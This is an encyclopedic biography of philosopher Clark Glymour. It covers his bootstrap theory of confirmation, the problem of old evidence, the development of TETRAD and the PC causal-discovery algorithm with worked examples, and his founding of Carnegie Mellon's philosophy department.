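# Clark Glymour, philosopher of science and pioneer of causal discovery

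## From chemistry to a theory of evidence: education and early posts

Clark Glymour (born 1942) is an American philosopher of science and an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he founded the philosophy department. His book *Theory and Evidence* (1980) gave a new account of how observations support scientific hypotheses. It also raised a puzzle for the rival account based on probability, and philosophers still debate it. In the 1980s he and his students began writing computer programs that search for causes in data without complete experiments. Hundreds of people now work on this line of research. He also holds a senior research post at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition.

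### Montana, New Mexico and Indiana

Glymour spent his teens in Butte, a copper-mining town in Montana. At fifteen or sixteen (his accounts differ), he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In *An Academic Biography*, a memoir he wrote for Carnegie Mellon University, he says reading Darwin left him asking "what are the borders of possible knowledge" and how we can get closer to them. He says the question has stayed with him since, and he gives it as his reason for moving to Carnegie Mellon.

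Glymour entered the University of Montana in 1960. In his first week he sat in on an adult evening course on the history of philosophy, and its teacher, Cynthia Schuster, became his mentor. Schuster had been a doctoral student of Hans Reichenbach, as Glymour told Richard Marshall in an interview for *3:AM*. Reichenbach belonged to logical empiricism, a movement that tried to explain scientific knowledge using logic, probability and physics. Glymour's father wanted him to become a lawyer, and for a time Glymour hid his new interest in philosophy from him.

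Montana required able-bodied male students to join the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. Glymour could put up with the marching but found the classes "morally obscene", and he stopped going. The university told him he would never graduate. At the end of his second year he transferred to the University of New Mexico.

Glymour thought little of the philosophers at his university. He already had enough credits for a philosophy major, so he added a second major in chemistry after picking up a book on atomic spectra in the university bookshop. He took degrees in both subjects and stayed for a year of graduate chemistry, which he spent trying unsuccessfully to make a molybdenum "sandwich" compound. By his own account, he was terrible in the laboratory and knew too little mathematics for theoretical work. During long nights in the laboratory, he read Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* and decided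 he could be that kind of philosopher.

Schuster recommended Glymour to a friend at Indiana University, Wesley Salmon, and the university admitted Glymour to its Department of History and Philosophy of Science. Glymour dates his studies there to 1965–69 in a tribute to another of his teachers. He took a semester off in 1968 to work on Eugene McCarthy's presidential campaign. He received his doctorate under Salmon in 1969, with a thesis on the logical empiricists' philosophy of science.

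### From Princeton to Pittsburgh

Princeton next hired him on a two-year contract with no prospect of renewal, though nobody had told him so. The department later changed the terms, again without telling him, and eventually voted to give him tenure. He then resigned and took a job at the University of Oklahoma because his wife disliked Princeton and wanted to live near her parents.

Short biographies tend to leave out Glymour's time at Oklahoma. He recalls two years there, a divorce, a year at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and a move to the University of Pittsburgh in 1979. Counting back from that move, he was at Oklahoma from about 1976 to 1978 and at Chicago in 1978–79. He warns in the memoir that he does not remember many dates, but the University of Pittsburgh's page *Clark Glymour* (2012) supports the end of this sequence. It lists him as a visiting fellow for 1979–80, coming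 from Illinois's Chicago Circle campus, so he may have arrived as a visitor. By 1983 he was publishing from Pittsburgh's Department of History and Philosophy of Science and had begun working with three of its graduate students on using computers to search for causes. Carnegie Mellon approached him in 1984.

### What was wrong with the older account

*Theory and Evidence* appeared soon after he reached Pittsburgh. It is about confirmation, the relation between evidence and a hypothesis it supports. The best-known account at the time was hypothetico-deductivism, in which a scientist deduces an observable consequence from a hypothesis and checks it. The hypothesis is supported if the consequence is true and refuted if it is false.

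This lets an observation support too many claims. If a hypothesis H entails an observation E, then H combined with any other claim also entails E. An observation of Mars that supports Kepler's laws would therefore equally support Kepler's laws together with a claim about the price of fish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the irrelevant-conjunction objection.

Glymour illustrated the point with Kepler's laws. Under the first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Under the second, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These two laws describe each planet separately, so three well-chosen observations of a single planet fix its orbit and a fourth can test both laws. Under the third law, the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its mean distance from the sun is the same for every planet, so testing it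 requires observations of at least two planets.

A hypothetico-deductivist will want to say that the difference is that the ellipse and area laws are needed to derive the observation and the period law is not. Glymour replied that this depends on how one writes the theory down. One can replace the ellipse law with "if the period law holds, the ellipse law holds", change the other axioms in the same way, and keep the period law unchanged. The new list has exactly the same consequences, but now nobody can derive anything about Mars without the period law. The new list looks perverse, but the logical empiricists had no account of what makes one set of axioms more natural than another, and Glymour thought that philosophers in 1980 were no better off.

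### Bootstrap testing

His own proposal was that scientists use some parts of a theory, together with data, to compute a value that tests another part. The theory pulls itself up by its own bootstraps. David Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, gives the definition in outline. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H relative to theory T when four conditions hold:

- E and H are together consistent with T.
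- Computations that use only hypotheses from T lead from E to a value for every quantity in H.
- Those values form an instance of H.
- Some other possible outcome of the same measurements, put through the same computations, would have given a counterexample to H.

The last condition keeps the procedure from being trivially circular, because a computation that would have supported H whatever the measurements were does not test H.

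A gas law gives a simple example. Suppose that the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas obey PV = rT, where r is a constant that nobody can measure directly. The readings P = 1, V = 2, T = 4 give 2 = 4r, so r = 0.5. This doesn't yet test the law, because some value of r will fit any single set of readings. A second set from the same gas, P = 2, V = 3, T = 12, does test it. The left side is 6, and 0.5 × 12 is also 6, so the law passes. If T had been 10, the right side would have been 5 and the law would have failed.

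Newton's argument for gravitation was one of Glymour's historical cases. Kepler's laws describe how planets move but do not mention force, so by themselves they cannot supply an instance of a law about forces. Newton therefore used another part of his own theory, the second law of motion, which relates force to mass and acceleration. This let him compute the forces acting on the planets from their motions, and those forces were instances of the inverse-square law. Carl Hempel's earlier theory of confirmation by instances could not account for this step because it required evidence and hypothesis to share a vocabulary.

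The approach has a surprising consequence, which Bas van Fraassen illustrated with three equations in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*. A, B and C are measurable, x, u and z are hidden, and the theory consists of A = x + u, B = u − z and C = x + z. Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates u, leaving A − B = x + z. If the measurements are A = 3 and B = 4, then x + z must be −1, so a reading of C = −1 supports the third equation and a reading of C = 1 would have refuted it. Without the first equation, neither of the other two can be tested, since some choice of hidden values will always fit the measurements. Adding a claim to a theory can therefore make the theory better tested, even though it also gives the theory more ways to be false.

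Van Fraassen thought that Glymour had clarified an important and pervasive part of scientific method, but that his account was incomplete. Scientists prefer varied evidence and dislike quantities that no measurement can determine. Glymour's definition accommodates both preferences without explaining why anyone should have them, whereas Bayesians, who measure support by probability, try to explain them.

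Roger Rosenkrantz's paper *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* went further. In his view, the tests in Glymour's examples are just predictions that different ways of calculating a hidden quantity will agree. The gas example fits this view well, because the law predicts that both sets of readings will give the same r. If a bootstrap test is only this kind of prediction, a Bayesian can adopt it without much difficulty.

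### Christensen's black raven

The more damaging criticism was technical. Christensen imagined a theory that makes two unrelated claims, that all ravens are black and that everything is God. Together they entail that a thing is "black if a raven" exactly when it is God. Someone who sees a black raven can use this equivalence to compute that the bird is God, which is an instance of pantheism. A white raven would have given the opposite result, so the test could have failed. All four conditions are therefore met, and on Glymour's account a black raven confirms pantheism.

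The same trick works on Kepler's laws. The theory entails that if Mars obeys the ellipse and area laws, Venus has the same ratio of period to distance as Mars. It also entails that if Mars violates them, the ratio for Venus is twice that for Mars. This second conditional holds trivially, because according to the theory Mars never violates them. Using these two conditionals, an astronomer could "test" the period law by observing Mars alone. Glymour had used this same case against hypothetico-deductivism, and the problem again came from an unnatural consequence of a natural theory.

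In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* (1983), Glymour accepted that the counterexamples made his formal definition untenable. He attributed the problem to its details and kept the idea that a theory's structure determines which evidence bears on which part of it. He added a restriction on the auxiliary hypotheses used in the computations. Under this rule, the hypothesis being tested must not make an auxiliary equivalent to a statement with a smaller vocabulary. The raven hybrid breaks the rule because, if everything is God, as the hypothesis says, then "black if a raven exactly when God" is equivalent to "black if a raven", which doesn't mention God.

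Douven and Meijs report in *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* that Glymour also stopped allowing a hypothesis to be used in its own test, which later writers called "macho-bootstrapping", under pressure from several critics. The gas example depends on this practice, since PV = rT is both the hypothesis being tested and the equation used to calculate r. One can save the example by treating r = PV/T as a definition and testing only the claim that r stays constant, but then one has to decide which statements in a theory are definitions.

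In *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?* (1986), Jan Żytkow proposed his own restriction and offered scientific cases in which Glymour's new rule excluded good evidence. John Earman and Glymour replied under the same title in 1988. In *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping* (1990), Christensen argued that the 1983 version was both too strict and too loose.

He said the revised rule was too strict because it ruled out ordinary medical reasoning. Suppose a scientist believes that all AIDS patients carry a certain virus, and that a patient has a certain antibody if and only if the virus is present. Finding the antibody in patients looks like good evidence that they all carry the virus, but the rule forbids that inference.

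To show that the revised definition was too loose, he imagined a believer who holds that all and only Zoroastrians will live forever, that anyone wearing a sudra (a sacred shirt) is a Zoroastrian, and that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda. The believer sees a neighbour in a sudra praying to Ahura Mazda. Under the revised definition, this sighting confirms the doctrine of eternal life. A sceptic who thinks that all and only Zoroastrians will *fail* to live forever could claim the same sighting as support.

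Christensen's diagnosis seems right, and it applies beyond these examples. Two people can hold theories with identical logical consequences and still disagree about what counts as evidence for what, because they have different reasons for believing the parts of those theories. A definition based only on the consequences cannot capture this difference. This does not undermine Glymour's description of Newton's reasoning, but it is a strong reason to doubt that a purely formal test for relevance is possible.

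### The problem of old evidence

"Why I Am Not a Bayesian", a chapter of the book, attacked the other main rival, Bayesian confirmation theory. Glymour wanted a theory of confirmation to do for scientific argument what logic does for deductive argument. A theory that failed at this might have other uses, he said, but would be no help in "understanding scientific reasoning". His best-known argument that Bayesian theory fails is the problem of old evidence.

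Subjective Bayesians treat probability as a rational person's degree of belief. The problem follows in four steps:

1. E is evidence for H only if it raises the probability of H, that is, if P(H|E) > P(H).
2. By Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).
3. If a person already knows E for certain, then P(E) = 1, and so P(E|H) = 1 as well.
4. The fraction therefore equals 1 and P(H|E) = P(H). What one already knows can support nothing.

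Evidence that is already known can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for about half a century that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, advances in a way Newtonian theory could not explain. When Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure in 1915, physicists counted it as strong support. Glymour added that Copernicus had argued from old observations, and Newton from laws that Kepler had already established.

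He also studied the history of relativity with John Earman, a philosopher of physics at Pittsburgh. They examined the origins and testing of both of Einstein's theories, mainly in the 1980s, according to Glymour's Carnegie Mellon research page. They had also edited a volume on the foundations of space-time theories with John Stachel in 1977.

One way out is to deny the third step. In *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (Error Statistics, 2017), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo doubted that most subjective Bayesians in statistics would give an observed event probability 1, as the statistician Jay Kadane does. But denying the step helps only a little. Suppose P(H) is 0.1 and H entails E. If E is surprising, with probability 0.2, learning it raises the probability of H to 0.5. If E is nearly certain, with probability 0.99, learning it raises the probability of H only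 to about 0.101. Mercury's orbit would then be evidence, but much weaker evidence than physicists thought.

Daniel Garber proposed a different solution. Unlike real scientists, textbook Bayesian agents know all of logic, so they see at once everything that a theory entails. On this view, Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory entailed the motion of Mercury, and learning this could raise his confidence in the theory even though the motion itself was already known.

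This plausibly explains what changed in 1915, but it is less successful at explaining why Mercury's orbit is evidence. The orbit supports the theory even for a student who learns the theory and the derivation together and so has nothing to discover later. Glymour also notes in his memoir that Einstein repeatedly used the perihelion as a constraint while constructing his theory, and a theorist who builds in a result from the start has less left to discover. Colin Howson, who himself defends Bayesian confirmation, argues that replies like Garber's have serious internal faults and cannot solve the problem in general.

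The other main reply uses counterfactual probabilities, judging E by how much it *would* raise a person's confidence in H if the person did not already know E. Someone ignorant of Mercury's anomaly would consider the figure that general relativity gives improbable, so learning it would raise the theory's probability a good deal. This reply correctly counts Mercury's orbit itself as evidence for the theory, whereas in Garber's reply the support comes from a discovery about logic.

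The supposition is hard to make precise. Knowledge of Mercury's orbit is connected to much else, such as planetary tables and the record of failed attempts to explain the orbit within Newtonian theory, and there may be no fact about what someone without that knowledge would believe. If a theorist devised H to explain E, a person ignorant of E might never have thought of H. A Bayesian can stipulate the missing probabilities, but then they are no longer anyone's actual degrees of belief, which is what subjective Bayesians said probabilities were. Going back to the opinions people held before they had the evidence does not help much either, and van Fraassen thought such attempts fail for several reasons.

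So Garber's reply explains only a change of mind, and the counterfactual reply explains only a standing relation of support. The philosophers of science Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, whom Bayesian Spectacles quotes in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, still rank the problem among "the most troubling and persistent challenges" for Bayesian confirmation theory. Van Fraassen pointed out, however, that Glymour's own theory does not address the closely related question of whether evidence gathered after a theory has predicted it deserves extra weight.

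Glymour never objected to Bayesian methods as tools. He told Marshall that Bayesian statistics is "a useful technology and a bundle of mythology". He said that working analysts almost never ask themselves what they believe. Instead, they pick starting probabilities that are mathematically convenient and not absurd, vary them to see whether the results change, and use them to guide a search among possible models.

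## Finding causes by computer: the work with Spirtes, Scheines and Kelly

Glymour had the idea of searching for causes by computer during a leave from Princeton, while reading work by Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner on causal models in sociology. They had shown in a few simple cases that rival causal explanations leave different statistical patterns in data. In his Carnegie Mellon University memoir, Glymour recalls wondering whether an algorithm could find every such pattern in any data set and work out which causal explanations would account for them. He calls this a "silly idea" that he was too ignorant not to try. At Pittsburgh he recruited three graduate students to work on it, Richard Scheines, Kevin Kelly and Peter Spirtes, who all later joined him at Carnegie Mellon.

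### Tetrads

They began with a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman had studied at the start of the twentieth century. Suppose a single hidden cause, such as general intelligence, influences four test scores with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and nothing else connects the scores. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their strengths. The correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 is 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives 0.63 × 0.48, which is also 0.3024. The products match whatever the four strengths are, so a mismatch in the data is evidence against a single hidden cause. Costner saw that other hidden structures imply other sets of these "tetrad" equations.

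In 1982 nobody had a general rule for which causal diagrams imply which equations. Scheines recalls in *Computation and Causation* that he would bring a conjecture to Glymour's office two or three times a week. Glymour would produce a complicated counterexample, and they would work through it by hand, getting a different answer each time. After one especially long session, Glymour suggested writing a program to do it. Scheines bought a book on the programming language Pascal and wrote the program. Kelly wrote a more elegant and general version in LISP, then left the project for formal learning theory, the study of which methods of inquiry are sure to reach the truth eventually, and on which problems. Spirtes joined a few years after Scheines and devised many of the later algorithms and proofs.

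The software became TETRAD, and the four men explained its method in *Discovering Causal Structure* (1987). A user supplied a first model, and the program computed the tetrad equations that the model implied and tested them on the data. It then looked for causal links to add that would remove the failed equations while keeping the ones that passed. When several links did equally well, it followed all of them. Commercial programs of the time had to re-estimate the whole model numerically at every step, so in practice they could follow only one.

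In *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), Glymour reports a large simulation that compared the two approaches on models typical of social science. The commercial methods found the true model in 11 to 13% of cases, while TETRAD returned a set of models that included the true one in more than 90%. A set is more likely to contain the true model than a single answer is to be correct, so the fairer comparison is with one model drawn at random from TETRAD's set, which was correct more than 40% of the time. Outside simulation the evidence was thin. The book had one independently verified success, about which Glymour wrote "Perhaps we were lucky", in which the method worked out the order of several questions in a well-known questionnaire.

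### Causal graphs and two assumptions

TETRAD could only repair a model that someone had already proposed. Building one from nothing is much harder because there are so many candidates. A causal graph shows variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, and six allow 3,781,503. Scheines calculates that nine variables allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ graphs if feedback is included. A program can't check that many one by one, so it needs a way to rule out large groups of graphs at once.

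Two assumptions make this possible by connecting graphs to statistics:

- The causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not cause.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph, and none from influences that happen to cancel.

The first generalises an idea of Hans Reichenbach and Glymour's supervisor Wesley Salmon that two effects of a common cause are no longer correlated once the cause is held fixed.

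The group still lacked a quick way to read off all the independences that a graph implies. They found one in 1989, when "the lights came on" as they read *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Under Pearl's rule, d-separation, a graph implies that two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path collide there. A collision blocks the path unless the variable where the arrows meet, or one of its effects, is held fixed.

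### How the PC algorithm works

In 1990 Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published a general search procedure that was correct but too slow to use. The next year Spirtes and Glymour published a faster one, the PC algorithm, named after Peter and Clark. It assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe its steps:

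1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent. Then delete links between variables that become independent when one neighbour is held fixed, then two neighbours, and so on. Record which variables were held fixed for each deletion.
3. Find every trio in which A and B are each linked to C but not to each other. If C was not among the variables held fixed when the A–B link was deleted, point both arrows at C.
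4. Direct any remaining link that would otherwise create a cycle or a new collision.

In the chain X→Y→Z, with variables scaled to have variance 1 and coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5, X and Z correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the algorithm at first keeps the link between them. With Y held fixed, the numerator of their partial correlation is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the algorithm deletes the link and records Y. It keeps the other two links because X and Y still correlate at about 0.76 given Z, and Y and Z at about 0.33 given X. Because Y was recorded, step 3 draws no arrows. The output is X–Y–Z with no directions, which is correct because X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z imply the same independence as the original chain, so these tests cannot distinguish the three graphs.

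In X→Z←Y, with both coefficients 0.6, X and Y are uncorrelated, so the algorithm deletes their link without holding anything fixed. Z is therefore not recorded as a variable held fixed to remove the link, so the algorithm points both arrows at Z. This works because holding Z fixed creates a correlation between its causes: if Z has a given value and X is high, Y is probably low. The partial correlation is (0 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36), or about −0.56. If Z were instead the middle of a chain or a common cause, X and Y would be correlated, and the correlation would disappear when Z was held fixed.

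The PC algorithm cannot infer causation from a correlation between two variables alone, which is consistent with what statisticians had long taught. Scheines argues that they were wrong to assume the same limit applies to larger systems. Suppose that A and B are independent, that each is correlated with X and, through X, with Y, and that each becomes independent of Y once X is held fixed. Under the two assumptions, X must then be a cause of Y, even if there may be unmeasured variables elsewhere.

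### From the 1993 book to a million variables

*Causation, Prediction and Search* (1993), by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, brought these results together. It included a search algorithm by Spirtes that allows for hidden common causes, and a method for predicting the effects of interventions, actions that set a variable from outside and override its usual causes. The method erases every arrow into that variable and keeps the arrows leading out of it. Scheines gives the example of smokers' tar-stained fingers, which are correlated with lung cancer. Handing out tar-dissolving soap would cut the arrow from smoking to stains, but it would not change the cancer rate, because no arrow leads from stains to cancer. A causal graph joined to a probability distribution in this way is called a causal Bayes net.

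The group later scaled the search up with a different kind of algorithm, Fast Greedy Equivalence Search. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* explains that it starts with no links and repeatedly adds the link that most improves a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. When no addition helps, it removes links as long as that improves the score.

In 2017 Joseph Ramsey, Glymour and two colleagues tested it on simulated data with a million normally distributed variables and only 1,000 cases. Each variable had two neighbours on average, so the program had to find about a million true links among some 500 billion possible pairs. It recovered most of them, and few of the links it reported were false. The sparseness of the graph matters to this result, because the algorithm does worse and runs more slowly on densely connected networks, according to *Causal Discovery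 for fMRI data*, a guide to using such methods on brain scans. The simulated data also met the algorithm's assumptions by construction, so the test shows that the search is feasible at this scale, but not that real data meet the assumptions.

### Are the assumptions true?

This was the main complaint of the philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman in *The Grand Leap* (1996, reprinted 2009), their review of the 1993 book. They granted that the algorithms were computationally impressive, but said that they solved a problem far removed from drawing causal conclusions from imperfect data. They also said that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines claimed to need no knowledge of the subject under study, yet had "no real success stories to report".

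Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) defended the book in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. Its theorems establish what the algorithms will find if the stated assumptions hold. The book also argues directly for the Markov condition, on the grounds that it must hold in any system without feedback whose variables are fixed by their causes, provided that the outside influences are independent of one another, and that almost all experience with systems that people can test repeatedly supports it. Freedman and Humphreys repeated in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999) that the approach was "fatally flawed".

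The philosopher Nancy Cartwright offered a counterexample to the Markov condition. A factory makes a chemical by a process that works, by chance, on 80% of days, and it emits a pollutant on exactly those days. The factory is the common cause of both. If the Markov condition held, the chemical and the pollutant would be independent on days when the factory runs, so they would occur together on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of those days. They actually occur together on 80%. Glymour challenges doubters to build such a system out of household materials. He argues that when a supposed common cause doesn't fully explain a correlation, scientists normally conclude that they have described the cause incompletely. That is reasonable for factories, but it makes the condition depend on a complete list of variables, and a social scientist with a fixed set of survey answers often cannot tell whether the list is complete.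 Humphreys and Freedman had a good argument here, although the difficulty affects ordinary regression too.

Faithfulness can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose X→Y is 0.5, Y→Z is 0.6 and X→Z is −0.3. The indirect effect of X on Z is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which cancels the direct effect of −0.3. The PC algorithm finds X and Z uncorrelated and deletes the link between them, although it exists. That leaves X–Y–Z, and because the algorithm did not condition on Y to separate X and Z, it points both arrows at Y. The resulting graph has Z causing Y, when in fact Y causes Z. More data will not reveal the mistake, because the wrong graph fits these correlations perfectly.

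Spirtes and his colleagues proved that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are picked at random. Glymour also drew a practical argument from an experiment in Texas and Georgia. The two states paid randomly chosen prisoners for six months after their release, and police rearrested them at the same rate as other released prisoners. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the money had discouraged people from working, that unemployment had pushed them towards crime, and that the money must therefore have reduced crime by an equal amount in some other way. Cartwright replied that whether unemployment causes crime is a factual question, which nobody should settle by a preference for simple graphs. Glymour answered that if perfect cancellation is always a serious possibility, no experiment could ever show that a treatment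 has no effect.

### No guarantee at any fixed sample size

Near-cancellation is a more serious problem than exact cancellation. If the direct effect in the last example is −0.29 instead of −0.3, X and Z correlate at 0.01. The standard error of a correlation is roughly one over the square root of the sample size, so an analyst needs about 40,000 cases before 0.01 is two standard errors from zero. With a direct effect of −0.299, the analyst needs about four million. As the sample grows, the PC algorithm will almost surely become right about any particular system that satisfies faithfulness, but no sample size is large enough for every such system.

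The epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Larry Wasserman pressed this objection in the late 1990s. Glymour's group accepted the mathematics, and Scheines and Spirtes joined the two critics in writing a 2003 paper on the problem, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi recommends in his reading list *Causal Inference* (2012). On its research page, *Theory of Causation*, the Carnegie Mellon University department concedes that convergence does not show how likely a result is to be near the truth at a given sample size. Kelly, by then working on learning theory, proved with Conor Mayo-Wilson that data can make a method of this kind reverse a causal arrow any number of times before it settles. In simulations with the group's own software, they produced two reversals in a row.

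Spirtes and Jiji Zhang responded by strengthening faithfulness to also rule out near-cancellations. This restores the missing guarantee, but the stronger assumption is less believable. *Causal Razors* (Lam 2023) cites work by Caroline Uhler and colleagues showing that near-failures of faithfulness are frequent, and gives a plausible example. Contraceptive pills slightly raise the risk of stroke, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises that risk too. If the two effects nearly balance, a modest sample will show no connection between the pill and stroke, and the PC algorithm will delete the link.

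Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Lin and Zhang (2018), in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, start from the fact that no algorithm converges to the truth for every possible causal Bayes net, so its designer has to choose where it will fail. Robins and Wasserman's objection therefore limits what users can justifiably claim. A graph from the PC algorithm is a good source of hypotheses to test by experiment, but acting on it without experiments is unwise unless there is separate reason to think that the effects involved do not nearly cancel.

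### The PC algorithm in 2026

The algorithm is now a standard tool and a common starting point for new methods. Averin and colleagues compare six general software libraries, all of which include some version of it. They consider its most fragile requirement to be that every statistical test is correct, since wrongly deleting one edge can misdirect arrows elsewhere in the graph. The original version could also give different graphs when the variables were listed in a different order, a fault that a 2014 revision corrected.

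Speed is another weakness, because in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of neighbours of the best-connected variable. In *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) present an algorithm for which the number of tests depends instead on the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another by arrows whose direction the tests cannot determine. This group is often much smaller than the set of neighbours. They also prove that no method based on such tests can do substantially better.

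Error guarantees have also improved. In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) modify the PC algorithm to limit the expected share of false discoveries in a finite sample, assuming a very weak form of faithfulness. If no variable has more than four neighbours and each test uses a threshold of 0.01, the limit is 5%, plus the chance that a preliminary step misses a link. This partly answers Robins and Wasserman, but only for linear systems with normally distributed noise and no hidden common causes. The limit also covers only false claims of dependence. In the cancellation example above, the graph with the reversed arrow would count as free of false discoveries, because every variable in the true graph is linked to every other.

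Other researchers have gone beyond independence tests. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni 2026) reviews methods that use the shape of the noise distribution. If the noise in the chain X→Y→Z is not normally distributed, predicting Y from X leaves errors that are independent of X, but predicting X from Y leaves errors that still depend on Y. This asymmetry makes it possible to direct both arrows, which the PC algorithm had to leave undirected. These methods need the additional assumption that the noise is not normal, and the closer the noise is to normal, the harder the asymmetry is to detect.

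### The priority question with Pearl

In his 2018 interview with Marshall, Glymour said that he, Spirtes and Scheines had created the causal interpretation of Bayes nets and the first correct algorithms for finding them. He said that Pearl had "thrice denied" that the graphs have a causal interpretation, and seemed to have changed his mind only when he learned of Spirtes's discoveries. Glymour also called Pearl's work "wonderful" and "crucial".

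Pearl's writing supports part of this. In the preface to *Causality* (2000), he says that when he began his 1988 book he saw causal relations as a useful way of organising probabilities, but that he had since come to think them more fundamental. Elsewhere in the book he credits Spirtes's 1991 lecture in Uppsala. One slide showed how a causal graph changes when someone manipulates a variable, and Pearl describes it as a key to his account of intervention.

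The record on algorithms is more mixed than Glymour's remark suggests. In 1987 George Rebane and Pearl published a method for recovering causal graphs from data that already used collisions to direct arrows, though it worked only for graphs with at most one path between any two variables. The 1990 procedure by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines did not have this restriction. Glymour wrote in 1999 that faster versions soon followed, some from Pearl and his student Thomas Verma and others from Carnegie Mellon. Ni similarly credits Verma and Pearl with the account of which graphs independence tests cannot tell apart, and Spirtes and his colleagues with the framework for search.

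Neither group invented the idea of modelling an intervention by overriding a variable's usual causes. Scheines says that his group first stated the graphical version coherently in 1989, but that the economist Trygve Haavelmo had anticipated it in 1943. Glymour's claim to credit is strongest for the general search algorithms and for reading the graphs causally when Pearl did not. Those algorithms, however, depended on Pearl's idea of d-separation.

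## Building a philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon

In 1984 Carnegie Mellon had a few philosophy teachers in its history department but no philosophy department. Its president, Richard Cyert, wanted a chapter of Phi Beta Kappa, the oldest American honour society for the liberal arts, which required universities with a chapter to have a philosophy department. The search committee included the logician Dana Scott, who had been Glymour's colleague at Princeton, and the statisticians Jay Kadane and Stephen Fienberg. Kadane and Fienberg had long wanted to bring in Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher of statistics, and expected Glymour to hire him.

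Glymour had good reasons to refuse the offer. He describes his Pittsburgh post as a "sinecure" in one of the country's highest-ranked departments, and the new salary was only somewhat higher. Cyert wanted a department focused on logic and the philosophy of the social sciences, both minor interests of Glymour's. Glymour also didn't trust the academic vice-president, who promised eight to twelve positions.

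Glymour accepted the job at Carnegie Mellon because it gave him the freedom to hire. Spirtes, Scheines and Kelly were about to finish their doctorates and leave, and he knew that he could not continue the search for causes alone. He told Sprenger (2013) in an interview for *The Reasoner* that he knew the work was close to a breakthrough and took the job to keep his collaborators together.

### Hiring

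Glymour told Sprenger that the department's one special requirement for appointments is that a candidate's research must have a substantive bearing on mathematics, empirical science or public policy. He also wanted everyone in the department to have colleagues there who shared their research interests.

The first appointments followed both rules. Seidenfeld came from Washington University in St. Louis and the logician Wilfried Sieg from Columbia. Spirtes and Kelly joined as assistant professors, while Scheines lived on research grants until he got a regular post. The department started in an office at the back of the English department. Glymour moved the existing philosophy teachers in with him and insisted that the dean meet him there, so that the dean would see five people packed into one room.

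Glymour did not fire those teachers, but he told them that he would not reappoint or promote anyone who had not published good papers. All of them left except David Carrier, who had tenure and later moved to another university. Glymour regretted losing one of them, Ernie Alleva, who spent much of his time with undergraduates and was the university's lightweight wrestling champion.

The rule about shared interests also led to a failure. The English department wanted to dismiss a computational linguist, David Evans, because he worked with computer scientists instead of his English colleagues. Glymour took him into the philosophy department, and Cyert agreed to pay for three more linguists. When the vice-president stalled for months, Glymour emailed every department head at the university to announce that he was making the appointments anyway, and he then received the money. By Glymour's account,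 the linguists were quarrelsome. All but one eventually left Carnegie Mellon. The department kept the money for their salaries and used it to hire in logic, ethics, philosophy of science and linguistics.

### Testing the introductory course

The previous teachers had taught introductory philosophy in many small sections. To free his new colleagues for other courses, Glymour replaced the sections with a single class of about 200 students each semester and taught it himself. He had no budget for a grader, so he sold his lecture notes to the students and hired one with the profits. The notes later became a textbook.

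The course taught reasoning through the history of philosophy, with many exercises in applying definitions to clear cases. To see whether it worked, Glymour tested students at the start and in the final exam with different sets of questions from the Law School Admission Test, which mostly require elementary logic or the consistent use of a definition. Students took the course in either autumn or winter, more or less at random, so he could compare those finishing in autumn with those starting in winter, then test the winter group again at the end. In his Carnegie Mellon University memoir, he reports a 20% improvement.

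This is a better design than testing one class before and after, because students may reason better in December than in September just from spending a term at university. The winter starters had also spent that term there, but without the course. With classes of 200, chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the average rose from 50 to 60 out of 100 and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the difference would be 2 points, a fifth of the gain.

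Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Glymour does not say whether the two sets of questions were equally difficult, and an easier second set would produce a gain by itself. He could have ruled this out by giving each set to half the students each time. The autumn finishers were also taking an exam that counted, while the winter starters may have had little reason to try hard. Any weak students who dropped the autumn course would be missing from the autumn group, while the winter group would still include students who would drop out later.

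Even a real gain would be narrow, because the questions tested the skill that students had practised in the exercises. The design can't show whether students reasoned better about other subjects, whether the effect lasted, or whether the small sections would have done as well.

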